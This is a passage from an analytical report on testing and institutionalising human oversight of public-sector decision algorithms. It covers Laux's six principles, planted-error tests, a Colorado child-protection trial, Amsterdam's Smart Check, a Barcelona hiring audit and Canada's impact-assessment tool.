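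A deadline for justifying existing systems would cover those that agencies adopted before the law. Later changes are harder to cover. ICE, for example, could have won approval for its original tool and then removed the release option. Talbert would have agencies reconsider notice and comment whenever a change substantially alters the available reasoning or the outcomes, which is a better trigger than a fixed date. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) goes further, arguing that systems which make many overlapping decisions need continuous oversight, with machines picking out the decisions that require human judgement. A council can't provide that oversight, but it could make its approval conditional on someone else providing it.

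### Uptake in 2025 and 2026

Lawmakers have adopted parts of the idea without its demand for proof. Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are developing rules for government AI that include inventories, impact assessments, central governance and human review, according to Spatola, who worries that such rules may still treat a reviewer's presence as evidence of judgement. In Europe, an article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, recommended randomised trials of human oversight, similar to Green's experiments, as part of the conformity assessment that a high-risk system must pass before sale. It also recommended barring the use of any system whose biases overseers couldn't prevent. The final Act requires no such trials, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider its duty to make overseers aware of automation bias hard to enforce. A regulator could check a measured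 error rate much more easily than overseers' awareness of bias.

Researchers who build software for companies have come closer to the testing half of the proposal. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a way to evaluate an AI agent together with the people who review its work, and reports their combined reliability, cost and review burden. Under this method, a company must measure the reviewers' success rate or, if it can't, openly state the rate it assumes. Green's standard is stricter, because an agency that only assumed its reviewers' success would have no evidence to show the public.

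The EU has postponed its requirements for many high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit and education, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that, until then, contracts between buyers and sellers will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does.

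## Designing oversight bodies on the assumption that overseers fail

Green's process relies on agency staff and councillors who may lack the skill or the motive to judge an algorithm well. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from this problem and proposes rules for oversight roles that should still work when the people who fill them are incompetent or badly motivated. He aims to improve human control over the technology, and says explicitly that he is not arguing for removing that control.

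### Distrust as a source of trust

The idea comes from democratic theory. The sociologist Sztompka (1997) argued in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy* that democracies generate trust by institutionalising distrust. Elections, fixed terms of office and independent courts exist partly because office holders may abuse their power, and citizens who can fall back on these safeguards take less risk in trusting officials. The criminologist Braithwaite (1998) similarly argued that people can trust one another more freely in daily life if their institutions have enough distrust built in. One of his examples is the jury, because twelve jurors are harder to corrupt than one.

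Distrust in this sense is built into the rules and doesn't require citizens to think badly of their government. Bertsou (2019), in *Rethinking political distrust*, treats citizens' distrust of government as a threat to democracy and separates it from the "liberal distrust" that theorists consider beneficial. Sztompka also thought that the checks increase trust most when people use them sparingly, after serious breaches, which is a reason not to apply every check to every case.

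### Two kinds of overseer, two ways to fail

Laux sorts overseers by whether they can influence the initial decision. First-degree overseers can, such as the DWP employee who approves or refuses a flagged advance, or a doctor who chooses a treatment after an AI system has suggested one. Second-degree overseers, such as appeal bodies or auditors who read the system's logs, can only correct the result afterwards. Both kinds can oversee the same system. Meta's content moderators help decide whether a post stays on Facebook, and its Oversight Board hears appeals. In 2022 the Board decided to restore a post that the company's partly automated system had removed.

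Developers are harder to classify. Whoever sets the score above which a fully automated system blocks a credit card payment affects every later result. Laux would therefore give developers some oversight duties, case by case, particularly for systems that keep changing in use. Audits before sale are also hard to classify. Laux counts them as second-degree oversight, but an auditor who refuses to certify a product has more influence than any caseworker, because the refusal prevents all of the product's decisions.

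Either kind of overseer can lack competence or have the wrong incentives, which produces four problem areas:

| | Lack of competence | Wrong incentives |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree overseer | A caseworker trusts the score too much, or can't interpret it | A caseworker is bored, or has no time to form an independent view |
| Second-degree overseer | An auditor lacks the statistics to detect bias | An auditor is lenient so that the client will hire the firm again |

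Laux suggests that untrained appeal officers may be more prone to automation bias than the untrained caseworkers who make the first decision. In experiments he cites, laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, but the effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement, as a caseworker does. An appeal officer chooses between the algorithm and somebody else's judgement. This is consistent with Citron's observation that hearing officers presume the computer is right. Experts run the opposite risk of trusting their own judgement over a more accurate algorithm.

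### The six principles

Justification requires an organisation to show that its overseers are good enough for their role, with evidence of the kind Green demands. It addresses all four problems, because tests can measure the effects of workload and incentives as well as skill. The skills needed differ by role. A doctor who works with a medical AI needs medical knowledge, while the hospital's auditor may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education. Justification can backfire by hiding disagreement over what a good outcome is, as Laux warned about Green's reports.

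Under the AI Act, a provider that uses an outside body for its conformity assessment can choose that body, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Laux proposes periodical mandates for auditors, rotating them to weaken that motive. He expects that rotation may lower competence, because each new auditor has to learn how to vet the systems, so he suggests pairing it with a minimum standard of skill.

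A group is harder to corrupt than one person, which is the main reason to decide collectively. Groups may also judge better, because individual biases can cancel out and a diverse group sometimes outperforms experts. But groups can become polarised or amplify a shared error. Laux is confident that groups help with bad incentives but unsure whether they help with competence, because that depends on the decision rule.

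The fourth principle is limited competence of institutions, where "competence" means legal powers. Other institutions tend to defer to an oversight body known for technical skill, which makes it easier for that body to expand. Laux wants several second-degree bodies with comparable skill, so they can check one another. This mainly addresses their incentives, though competition might also improve their skill. The principle is hard to apply when only one body has the skill, because transferring its powers to a less able one is difficult to justify. Private deployers could use the principle too, since Braithwaite (1997) had already extended the separation of powers to the internal organization of companies.

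Laux thinks a market of competing oversight providers could work, and points to Airbus and Boeing, which developed rival approaches to whether a pilot can override the automation. The comparison seems weak because airlines want aircraft that don't crash, whereas an AI provider that buys an audit may mostly want a certificate. Auditors could then compete on leniency, the problem that rotation is supposed to solve.

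Justiciability and accountability mean that people can challenge bad oversight through appeals, complaints to a regulator or lawsuits. Laux also raises the possibility of holding overseers liable for negligence, as doctors already are. He expects justiciability and accountability to help with all four problems, but only if people know enough about the oversight to see where it failed. Liability could backfire by making an operator in a moral crumple zone pay damages on top of taking the blame, unless whoever set the workload and chose the tool can also be held liable.

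Transparency covers the oversight as well as the algorithm. People tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved, so a deployer has a motive to exaggerate the human's role. Laux wants organisations to disclose, in terms laypeople can understand, whether the involvement is real, whether the overseers use AI, and how well they did in tests. He thinks technical standards under the AI Act should require organisations to disclose overseers' performance. Disclosing only that a human is involved could give the false assurance that worries Green.

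His table of expected effects, in simplified form, is:

| Principle | First-degree competence | Second-degree competence | First-degree incentives | Second-degree incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Periodical mandates | Doesn't apply | May harm | Doesn't apply | Helps |
| Collective decisions | May help | May help | Helps | Helps |
| Limited powers | Doesn't apply | May help | Doesn't apply | Helps |
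| Justiciability and accountability | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Transparency | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

These predictions come from design reasoning, and nobody has tested the six principles together. Where a principle applies to both kinds of overseer, the table lists the same predicted effect for each. Laux attributes this to the generality of his analysis and expects differences in particular systems.

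### Two people for every match

Remote biometric identification recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under the draft AI Act that Laux analysed, nobody could act on a match unless at least two people had verified and confirmed it. The draft didn't explain why it required two people for biometrics but not for other high-risk systems. Laux suggests reading the rule as a guard against bad incentives, since it stops one dishonest or careless officer from acting alone. He argues that if the aim is better judgement, the rule needs a third person, because combining only two opinions almost never improves them.

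In a hypothetical example, a system produces 1,000 true matches and 1,000 false ones. Reviewers judge independently, and each confirms 80 per cent of the true matches and mistakenly confirms 20 per cent of the false ones.

| Rule | True matches confirmed | False matches confirmed | Correct results out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 800 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Two reviewers, who must both confirm | 640 | 40 | 1,600 |
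| Three reviewers, by majority | 896 | 104 | 1,792 |

Adding a second reviewer prevents 160 false confirmations but loses 160 true ones, so the pair is no more accurate than one person. Adding a third does improve accuracy, as Laux says. But if the main worry is that police will arrest the wrong person, the pair is still better, because it makes 40 false confirmations and the group of three makes 104. Whether the Act should have required a third person therefore depends on which mistake it was meant to prevent.

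All of this assumes that the two reviewers judge independently. If the second sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the false confirmations go back up to 200. The Act as adopted requires the two people to verify the match separately, which should prevent copying, but both may still trust the same machine or misread the same blurred picture. It also lets EU or national law waive the rule where it would be disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the uses where a false match does the most harm.

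### The principles in a student grants office

Suppose a public office awards student grants and uses an algorithm to flag applications that may understate family income. Caseworkers decide on the flagged applications, and an outside firm audits the system every year. The office hires the firm and rewards caseworkers for refusals because it counts each one as money saved.

To satisfy the principle of justification, the office would test the caseworkers on files with known answers. It would drop the reward for refusals, since even a skilled caseworker could be influenced by it. The ministry that funds the office could also test the auditors by planting 50 known errors in the records and counting how many they find.

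Collective decisions take more staff time. If the office flags 6,000 applications a year and each takes one caseworker half an hour, the work takes 3,000 hours, and three-person panels for every file would take 9,000. If the office convenes a panel only when the first caseworker wants to refuse, in say 1,500 cases, the total is 4,500 hours. This is closer to Sztompka's sparing use of distrust, but the panels would never see a wrongly approved application, so the office would also need to send them a random sample of approvals. Panel members should record their votes before discussing the case.

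The ministry would choose the audit firm and replace it after a fixed term. The firm could demand data and publish its findings, but it couldn't redesign the algorithm, because it would then be auditing its own work. Only the ministry could suspend the system. Students who were refused would be told why and would have a right to appeal. The office would publish its caseworkers' error rates and the results of the planted-error test.

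This arrangement is much stronger than a caseworker with a score on a screen, but it would still miss a mistake that all of its members share. If everyone in the system, including whoever chose the test files, wrongly treats a grandparent's occasional gifts as family income, the caseworkers will appear accurate on the tests. A student's appeal to a court might be the first check to involve somebody who reads the rule differently.

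### Lessons from financial auditors

Of the measures in the package, rotation has the closest precedent, in financial auditing. Companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors, so these auditors have the same motive to please clients that Laux fears in AI auditors. EU law generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions. The United States requires the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years but lets the firm keep the client.

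Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, so researchers have a long record to study. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in a new audit firm's first three years than in its later years. This fits Laux's prediction that rotation reduces competence.

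Rotating individual partners looks more promising. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied China, where audit partners must rotate. Auditors there corrected companies' accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A plausible explanation is that partners are more careful when a successor will soon read their files. The firm probably keeps most of what it has learned about the client, but it also keeps its interest in the client's fees, so partner rotation leaves much of the commercial pressure in place.

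For AI audits, this suggests rotating the lead auditor often and the firm less often, and having someone other than the provider choose the firm. The evidence from accounting may not transfer well. An AI system can change so much in a year that an established auditor's knowledge is soon out of date, so rotation would lose less useful knowledge than it does in accounting. The effect of rotation would also be harder to measure, because accounting researchers can count corrections to a company's accounts, and AI auditing has no comparable record yet.

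## Experiments and pilots that test whether human oversight works

Green and Laux both want organisations to prove that their human oversight works. There is little research or guidance on what human oversight of AI should look like in practice, according to *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a brief on public benefits by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. But methods for testing oversight exist, and a few agencies and researchers have used them on real decisions.

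### Planting errors

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors and count how many they catch. An agency takes files whose correct answers it knows, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and mixes them into the normal queue. It must intercept these files before any decision takes effect, so that nobody loses money because of a test.

Suppose an agency wants to show that its reviewers catch at least 80 per cent of errors, and they catch 87 of 100 planted ones. A 95 per cent confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Here it runs from about 79 to 92 per cent, so the agency hasn't yet shown its claim. If the reviewers caught 174 of 200, the same success rate, the interval would narrow to between 82 and 91 per cent and support the claim. A more lenient convention sets only a lower limit on the true rate. For the original 100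 files that limit is about 80.5 per cent, so the agency would pass on the same data. Whoever sets the standard should therefore fix the statistical rule and the number of files before the test.

The calculation also assumes 100 independent attempts. If five reviewers handled 20 files each, one careless reviewer could account for most of the misses. If results from the same reviewer have even a modest correlation of 0.1, the 100 files contain about as much information as 34 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 72 to 95 per cent.

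An agency that doesn't plant errors has to wait for real ones. If 5 per cent of the algorithm's results are wrong, the agency needs about 2,000 cases to find 100 errors, and someone has to re-examine all 2,000 to identify them. At half an hour each, that takes 1,000 hours.

Planting errors is cheaper but less realistic. If half the files in a test are wrong, reviewers will soon expect errors and look harder than they would if one in twenty were wrong. Hiding the planted files among a couple of thousand ordinary ones keeps errors rare, which is closer to the real job.

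A published catch rate is close to meaningless without the rate of wrong overrides, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Suppose 2,000 cases contain 100 errors, and the reviewers catch 87 of them but also overturn 10 per cent of the 1,900 correct results. They miss 13 errors and add 190, so the review increases the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 203.

Finally, the agency has to know what counts as an error. This is easy when a claimant's income has been added up wrongly. Laux and Ruschemeier give a harder example, a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. If 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men get interviews, the women's rate is only 75 per cent of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But an overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination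 law has so far relied more on context than on such statistics. A tester who planted this result as an "error" would be measuring whether overseers agree with the provider.

### Comparing people, algorithms and pairs

An agency can test whether reviewers notice mistakes by planting errors in the cases they review. To find out whether reviewers improve decisions, it must compare how a person alone, the algorithm alone, and the two together perform on similar cases. If the two together do better than the person alone, the algorithm is useful, but there is evidence that human oversight improves the result only if they also do better than the algorithm alone.

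*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, which is what a reviewer does. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to make results worse when the AI was better. A likely reason is that a person who is worse at the task than the AI can't tell which of its answers to reject. The AI systems in these experiments are now several years old. If the pattern holds, reviewers would find it harder to improve on the decisions of more accurate systems.

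Most of these experiments took place outside the agencies that would use the results. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose prospective benchmarking, which would let an agency run part of the comparison on its own cases. When the agency adopts an AI tool, staff decide a random set of cases without it, and the agency compares the outcomes. The Social Security Administration, for example, could switch off Insight, its software for flagging quality problems in disability decisions, for a random set of claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, could have its investigators examine some cases without seeing the risk scores.

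Random assignment is essential. Engstrom and Ho describe an earlier attempt by the Social Security Administration to evaluate software that groups similar cases. The agency compared offices that had volunteered to use the software with offices that had refused. The volunteers worked faster and more accurately, but this could have been because of the software or because their managers were keen to improve things anyway.

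Random hold-out cases also show when a model is going out of date, give the agency a standard to hold a contractor to even if it can't see the contractor's code, and keep staff in practice. The main drawback is that some people don't get whatever benefit the tool brings. The staff may also not be a clean comparison, which is the main weakness of the test. Someone who has worked with Insight for a year may look only for the problems that Insight flags, even when it is switched off. The two sets of decisions would then agree, and the agency would mistake shared blind spots for accuracy. Engstrom and Ho suggest using people with substantial experience for the comparison.

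A hold-out set also covers only two of the three arrangements, people with the tool and people without it, so it can show that the tool helps but not that the reviewers do. To test the reviewers, the agency would need another random set of cases in which the algorithm's result stood without review, which the law often forbids.

Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, argue that ordinary agencies can readily run rigorous tests of people and machines working together. They cite the US Internal Revenue Service, which evaluated its telephone help line as it added machine assistance. They also think that adopting AI without evaluation probably violates due process, because the *Mathews* test depends on the risk of error, which is unknown until someone measures it. The help line is a relatively easy case because an expert can usually check whether a caller got the right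 answer about tax, whereas it is much harder to check whether a parent is neglecting a child.

Still, a small random sample can expose the worst failures. Ho and colleagues mention Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, which accused nearly 40,000 applicants and was wrong 93 per cent of the time. If officials had spent an afternoon carefully re-examining 20 accusations chosen at random, they would have expected to find 18 or 19 mistakes. An agency needs thousands of cases to show that its reviewers improve a good system.

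### A randomised trial in child protection

Randomised rollout, in which chance decides who gets the new system first, comes closest to measuring effects on people's lives. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran such a trial in a large Colorado county. When someone there reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers usually discusses the report and decides whether to send an investigator, which they do for about 30 per cent of reports.

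Between November 2020 and March 2022 the researchers randomly assigned families, with 4,681 children in total, to two groups. For one group, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 estimating the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, while for the other the same screen showed no score. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group. The model calculated the score mainly from the family's history with the agency and did not use the new allegation, which only the team knew about. Teams did not have to use the score, but they recorded it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

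To measure harm independently of the agency, Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit that earlier research associates with maltreatment and averaged them into a harm index.

| Outcome | Change when the team had the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| High-priority admissions | 13% fewer | 0.112 |
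| Admissions for injury | 21% fewer | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 12% fewer | 0.335 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 44% fewer | 0.063 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 16% fewer | 0.585 |
| Intentional injury | 34% fewer | 0.142 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. All six outcomes moved in the right direction, but only the index combining them meets that threshold, and barely. The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them. When they counted distinct hospital visits instead, the p-value was 0.100. However, a fault sometimes hid the score from teams that should have seen it, and the children affected fared about the same as the control group, as one would expect if the score itself was helping.

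The results on equality are weaker. The gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others fell by 50 to 80 per cent, but the reductions were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after tracing it to an error in how a software command handled their data. They also found that teams without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and that this difference largely disappeared when teams had the score. However, the sample contains only 170 Black children.

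Teams that saw the score investigated high-scoring children no more often than the control teams did, so they weren't simply obeying it. But they chose better which children to investigate, and those they passed over came to less harm later than those the control teams passed over. Investigators were also more likely to find injuries on the children they visited. The teams' notes referred more often to siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suspect that the score saved the teams from piecing together the family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation.

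### Was the pair better than the algorithm?

The trial added an algorithm to human teams, but an agency that wants to justify human oversight has to show that people improve on the algorithm. The evidence on that question is a simulation, because Grimon and Mills couldn't let the algorithm decide alone. State law requires an investigation in some cases whatever the score, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history with the agency.

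Instead they simulated a rule that would have investigated the 30 per cent of children in the control group with the highest scores. Where the rule agreed with the human team's decision, they could use the real outcome. Where the team had investigated and the rule wouldn't have, they assumed in the rule's favour that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. For children whom only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of assumed benefits.

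Under realistic assumptions, children did better with the teams that had the score than under the simulated rule, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, pairing "would outperform algorithmic automation in efficiency and equity". That somewhat overstates the evidence on harm, although the simulation was deliberately generous to the rule. The equity claim has more support, because the rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the human teams did, without a larger reduction in harm for those children.

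They also asked whether the county should have forced teams to investigate the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. So the teams that saw the score had already found most of the children that a compulsory rule would have caught.

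The Colorado result is compatible with the less encouraging pooled experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-machine pairs do well when people are better at the task than the machine, and the Colorado teams knew about the allegation, which the algorithm did not have. Grimon and Mills suggest that designers consider deliberately reserving some information for people. A reviewer who sees only the file the algorithm sees has no such advantage, so the Colorado trial is not evidence for that kind of review.

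With half as many children, the standard error of the trial's main result would have been about 0.035, and the improvement of 0.05 would have been indistinguishable from chance. The tool wasn't especially expensive, at about $280,000 over two years, but few agencies could run a larger trial alone, and most counties don't receive enough reports to run even one this size.

### Amsterdam stops its own system

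A pilot can settle whether to adopt a system when its results are bad. In 2021, Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, an algorithm for selecting welfare applications to investigate. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city trained it on historical data and used 15 data points about each application. An enforcement department employee would check every application it selected, and at the end of the pilot the city would decide whether this way of working was better for its citizens.

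The city found bias when it tested the system. The early model unfairly singled out migrants and men, and the developers reweighted the training data to correct this, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a consultant's newsletter and not the strongest source. The register entry for the pilot then listed equal treatment among the system's advantages, citing the city's own bias analysis.

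On live applications, the system was biased again, this time in the other direction. A project summary published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund says that biases remained, including one against women, and The Digital Speaker also reports a bias against Dutch nationals. The city scrapped the system, called Smart Check. It had concluded that Smart Check was still not fair and effective, according to the Pulitzer Center's account of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

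Tests on old files had evidently not predicted how the revised model would treat new applicants. Reweighting balances the groups in the historical data, but future applicants may differ from past ones. Chance may also have played a part, because pilots are small. If a pilot covered 500 men and 500 women and flagged 10 per cent of the men and 13 per cent of the women, for example, the gap would be only about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be noise. A cautious city would still be right to stop, because an algorithm should be shown to be fair before it is used. But a pilot of that size couldn't have shown that the system was fair either.

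Smart Check is a good example of an agency producing evidence against its own project and acting on it. The city asked a clear question before the pilot started, and later gave journalists several versions of the algorithm and data on real applicants so that outsiders could examine its conclusion. The employee's check would not have solved the problem, just as case-by-case review does not correct the DWP's advances model.

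### When nobody records the human step

Testing reviewers after the fact requires a record of what they did, and some organisations don't keep one. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 records pairing candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022. An analyst there turns an employer's requirements into search terms, a commercial platform returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist from them.

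The audit covers the whole process but doesn't measure the human step separately. The agency kept no record of the search terms or of the analysts' reasons for leaving candidates out, and the vendor didn't disclose how its matching works. The data also lack candidates' qualifications and experience. For jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 79 per cent of the men's rate. Galdón-Clavell can't say how much of this gap comes from the candidates, the platform or the analysts.

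She comes closest to testing human oversight when she compares the people the search matched with the people the analysts shortlisted. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0 per cent of the matches and 14.6 per cent of the shortlist. The drop happened at the analysts' stage, but without data on qualifications it doesn't prove that they were biased. The agency could have learned far more by saving the search terms, asking analysts for a one-line reason for each rejection, and sometimes giving two analysts the same candidates.

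Legal testing requirements can miss the human step too. New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but Galdón-Clavell points out that the audit doesn't have to cover the process around the tool. In Barcelona, an audit limited to overall selection rates would have shown that men and women were about equally successful.

### Does the AI Act oblige anyone to test oversight?

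The AI Act does not expressly require providers or deployers to run experiments on their overseers, but Laux and Ruschemeier find a basis for some duty to check whether oversight works. Article 14 calls for effective oversight, and they treat effectiveness as the legal standard. They argue that a provider cannot meet this standard just by warning users about automation bias, because the requirement would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether the warning worked. On this reading, the provider, and arguably the deployer, must find out. The reading is plausible, but many high-risk duties have been postponed, so courts will probably not have a chance to confirm it for some time.

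A duty to check human oversight also demands less than a duty to test it experimentally. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" would be to test every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect neither the EU's legislators nor its standards bodies to require this because it is so expensive. A technical standard might instead offer a checklist of known causes and remedies, which psychologists would verify. Laux and Ruschemeier would also like standards to refer to the current state of research, so that the obligation becomes more demanding as knowledge improves. A checklist could establish that reviewers have a reasonable workload, but not how often they make mistakes.

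Oversight is also unlikely to be tested after something has gone wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment would usually cost too much and take too long for a lawsuit, so the parties would have to rely on expert testimony. If a deployer logged as little as Barcelona Activa did, the experts would have almost nothing to study.

Some systems are exempt from the duty. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that its system isn't high-risk even though it operates in a sensitive area, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. No authority reviews this decision before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support a decision may still steer it because of automation bias. The provider would need to test human oversight to know whether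 the exemption applies, but the exemption removes the rule that might have required such a test.

### From the test to daily use

Good results in a laboratory or a pilot may not last, because participants know that someone is watching and haven't had time to develop the growing reliance that Spatola found. Practice may not help much. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. Spatola also wants agencies to check whether careful review is realistic under time pressure, and whether staff can use their right to override in practice. Both depend on conditions in the office, so a laboratory experiment can't settle them for a particular agency.

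Small tests are also bad at detecting rare catastrophic errors. If a pilot of 1,000 cases contains none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Across the DWP's 1.4 million advances, that would be about 4,200 people.

Conditions also change over time. In Barcelona the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, though Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining the model or deliberately intervening. An audit in either year would have misrepresented the other.

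After 17 months, even the Colorado trial had not settled whether the tool's benefit lasts. The tool reduced harm by similar amounts for children who entered during the first three quarters of the trial, but had no visible effect for those who entered in the last quarter. Grimon and Mills think this is probably because they had too little time to observe the later children in hospital records, but the data can't rule out that the benefit was wearing off. When the trial ended, the county made the score available for every family, so it no longer had a control group. Keeping a small random share of families without a score, as Engstrom and Ho recommend, would have let the county check whether the benefit lasted. But it would also have meant withholding a tool that, on the county's best evidence, protects children from injury.

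## How an algorithmic impact assessment works

The Colorado trial needed 17 months and thousands of children, which is more than most agencies can manage. An impact assessment requires far fewer resources because it is a written exercise and the deployer need not run an experiment.

### From environmental law to algorithms

The idea of an algorithmic impact assessment comes from the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law that took effect in 1970. Before a federal agency goes ahead with a major project that would significantly affect the environment, such as a dam, it must write a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives. Agencies have traditionally published a draft, invited comments and answered them in the final version.

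In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Act lets an agency choose a harmful project as long as its decision is informed. Opponents enforce the Act by suing, and they can ask a judge to halt a project until the agency fixes an inadequate statement. These lawsuits have been less of a threat since 2025, when the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a statement should cover.

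Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker adapted the model in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research centre then part of New York University. They proposed that an agency assess its existing and planned systems for unfairness and bias, and let outside researchers study the effects over time. The agency would publish its assessments before acquiring a system, when dropping the project is still fairly cheap, and ask for comments. People could then challenge an inadequate assessment, or a harmful system that the agency had failed to correct. Unlike Green's proposal, theirs would not require a public vote before the agency could proceed.

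### What an assessment can achieve

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst separates two aims of the assessments, which are to make developers think about harm early enough to change the design and to produce documents from which regulators can learn. He expects the first to be difficult in the short term. Only the developer knows enough to write the assessment, so a requirement to write one depends on the developer's cooperation. A company's interest in profit will influence what it writes, and so will its interest in avoiding liability, since a frank account of possible bias would be very useful to someone suing the company.

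Selbst is more hopeful about the second aim, because it doesn't require full compliance. A regulator can learn how an industry builds its systems even from patchy documents. He also thinks writing them could, over time, become part of a wider change in the industry's culture.

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins and colleagues argue that an "impact" is a construct that people agree to evaluate in place of the harm itself. Whoever defines the impacts therefore also decides what the organisation has to answer for. Metcalf and colleagues worry that organisations will choose metrics that are easy for them to handle but far removed from the harm people suffer. For example, a benefits agency might record the impact of a fraud model as a short delay in payment, when the harm to a particular claimant was an eviction.

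This is a problem for Selbst's second aim as well as his first, because regulators learn mostly about the impacts that somebody already thought to put on the form.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has required federal departments to complete algorithmic impact assessments since 2020. The requirement comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government launched in 2019 and has amended several times. The Secretariat is the staff of the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that sets rules for the federal administration. The directive covers only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020.

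Canada's directive reaches further than Article 22 of the GDPR in one important respect. According to Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that makes or supports a decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision. A Canadian equivalent of the DWP's advances model would probably need an assessment.

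The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 and 34. A department goes through these steps:

1. At the start of the design phase, it answers the risk questions. They are worth up to 169 points, and the total is the raw impact score.
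2. It answers the mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points. Ten of these are for consultation, and 67 are for measures such as checks on data quality, audit trails, an appeal process and privacy protection.
3. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the attainable mitigation points, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. If it earns less, it deducts nothing.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four impact levels, which determine the department's duties.
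5. Before launch, it answers the questions again for the system it actually built, and publishes the final results in English and French on a government website.

Questions about data carry up to 55 risk points and questions about the effects on people up to 52. The project can add 22, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8. A system with the worst possible answers on both its effects and its type of decision would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, which alone would put it only at Level II. It would almost certainly pick up more points elsewhere, since decisions that seriously affect people tend to use personal data. But the score measures the riskiness of the whole project, and only partly how badly it could hurt someone, as Metcalf and colleagues would expect.

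The 2023 text of the directive attaches these duties, among others, to the levels:

| Level | Peer review | Human role | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (0–25%) | None | The system may decide alone | None | None |
| II (26–50%) | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | Documentation | None |
| III (51–75%) | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | Deputy head |
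| IV (76–100%) | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the senior official who runs the department. A department can also meet the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Duties that apply at every level include taking legal advice, testing for bias, monitoring results and telling people how to challenge a decision.

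The Canadian government amended the directive again in June 2025 to strengthen testing, transparency and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2026 guidance, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the impact level.

### How strong mitigation can remove the human decision

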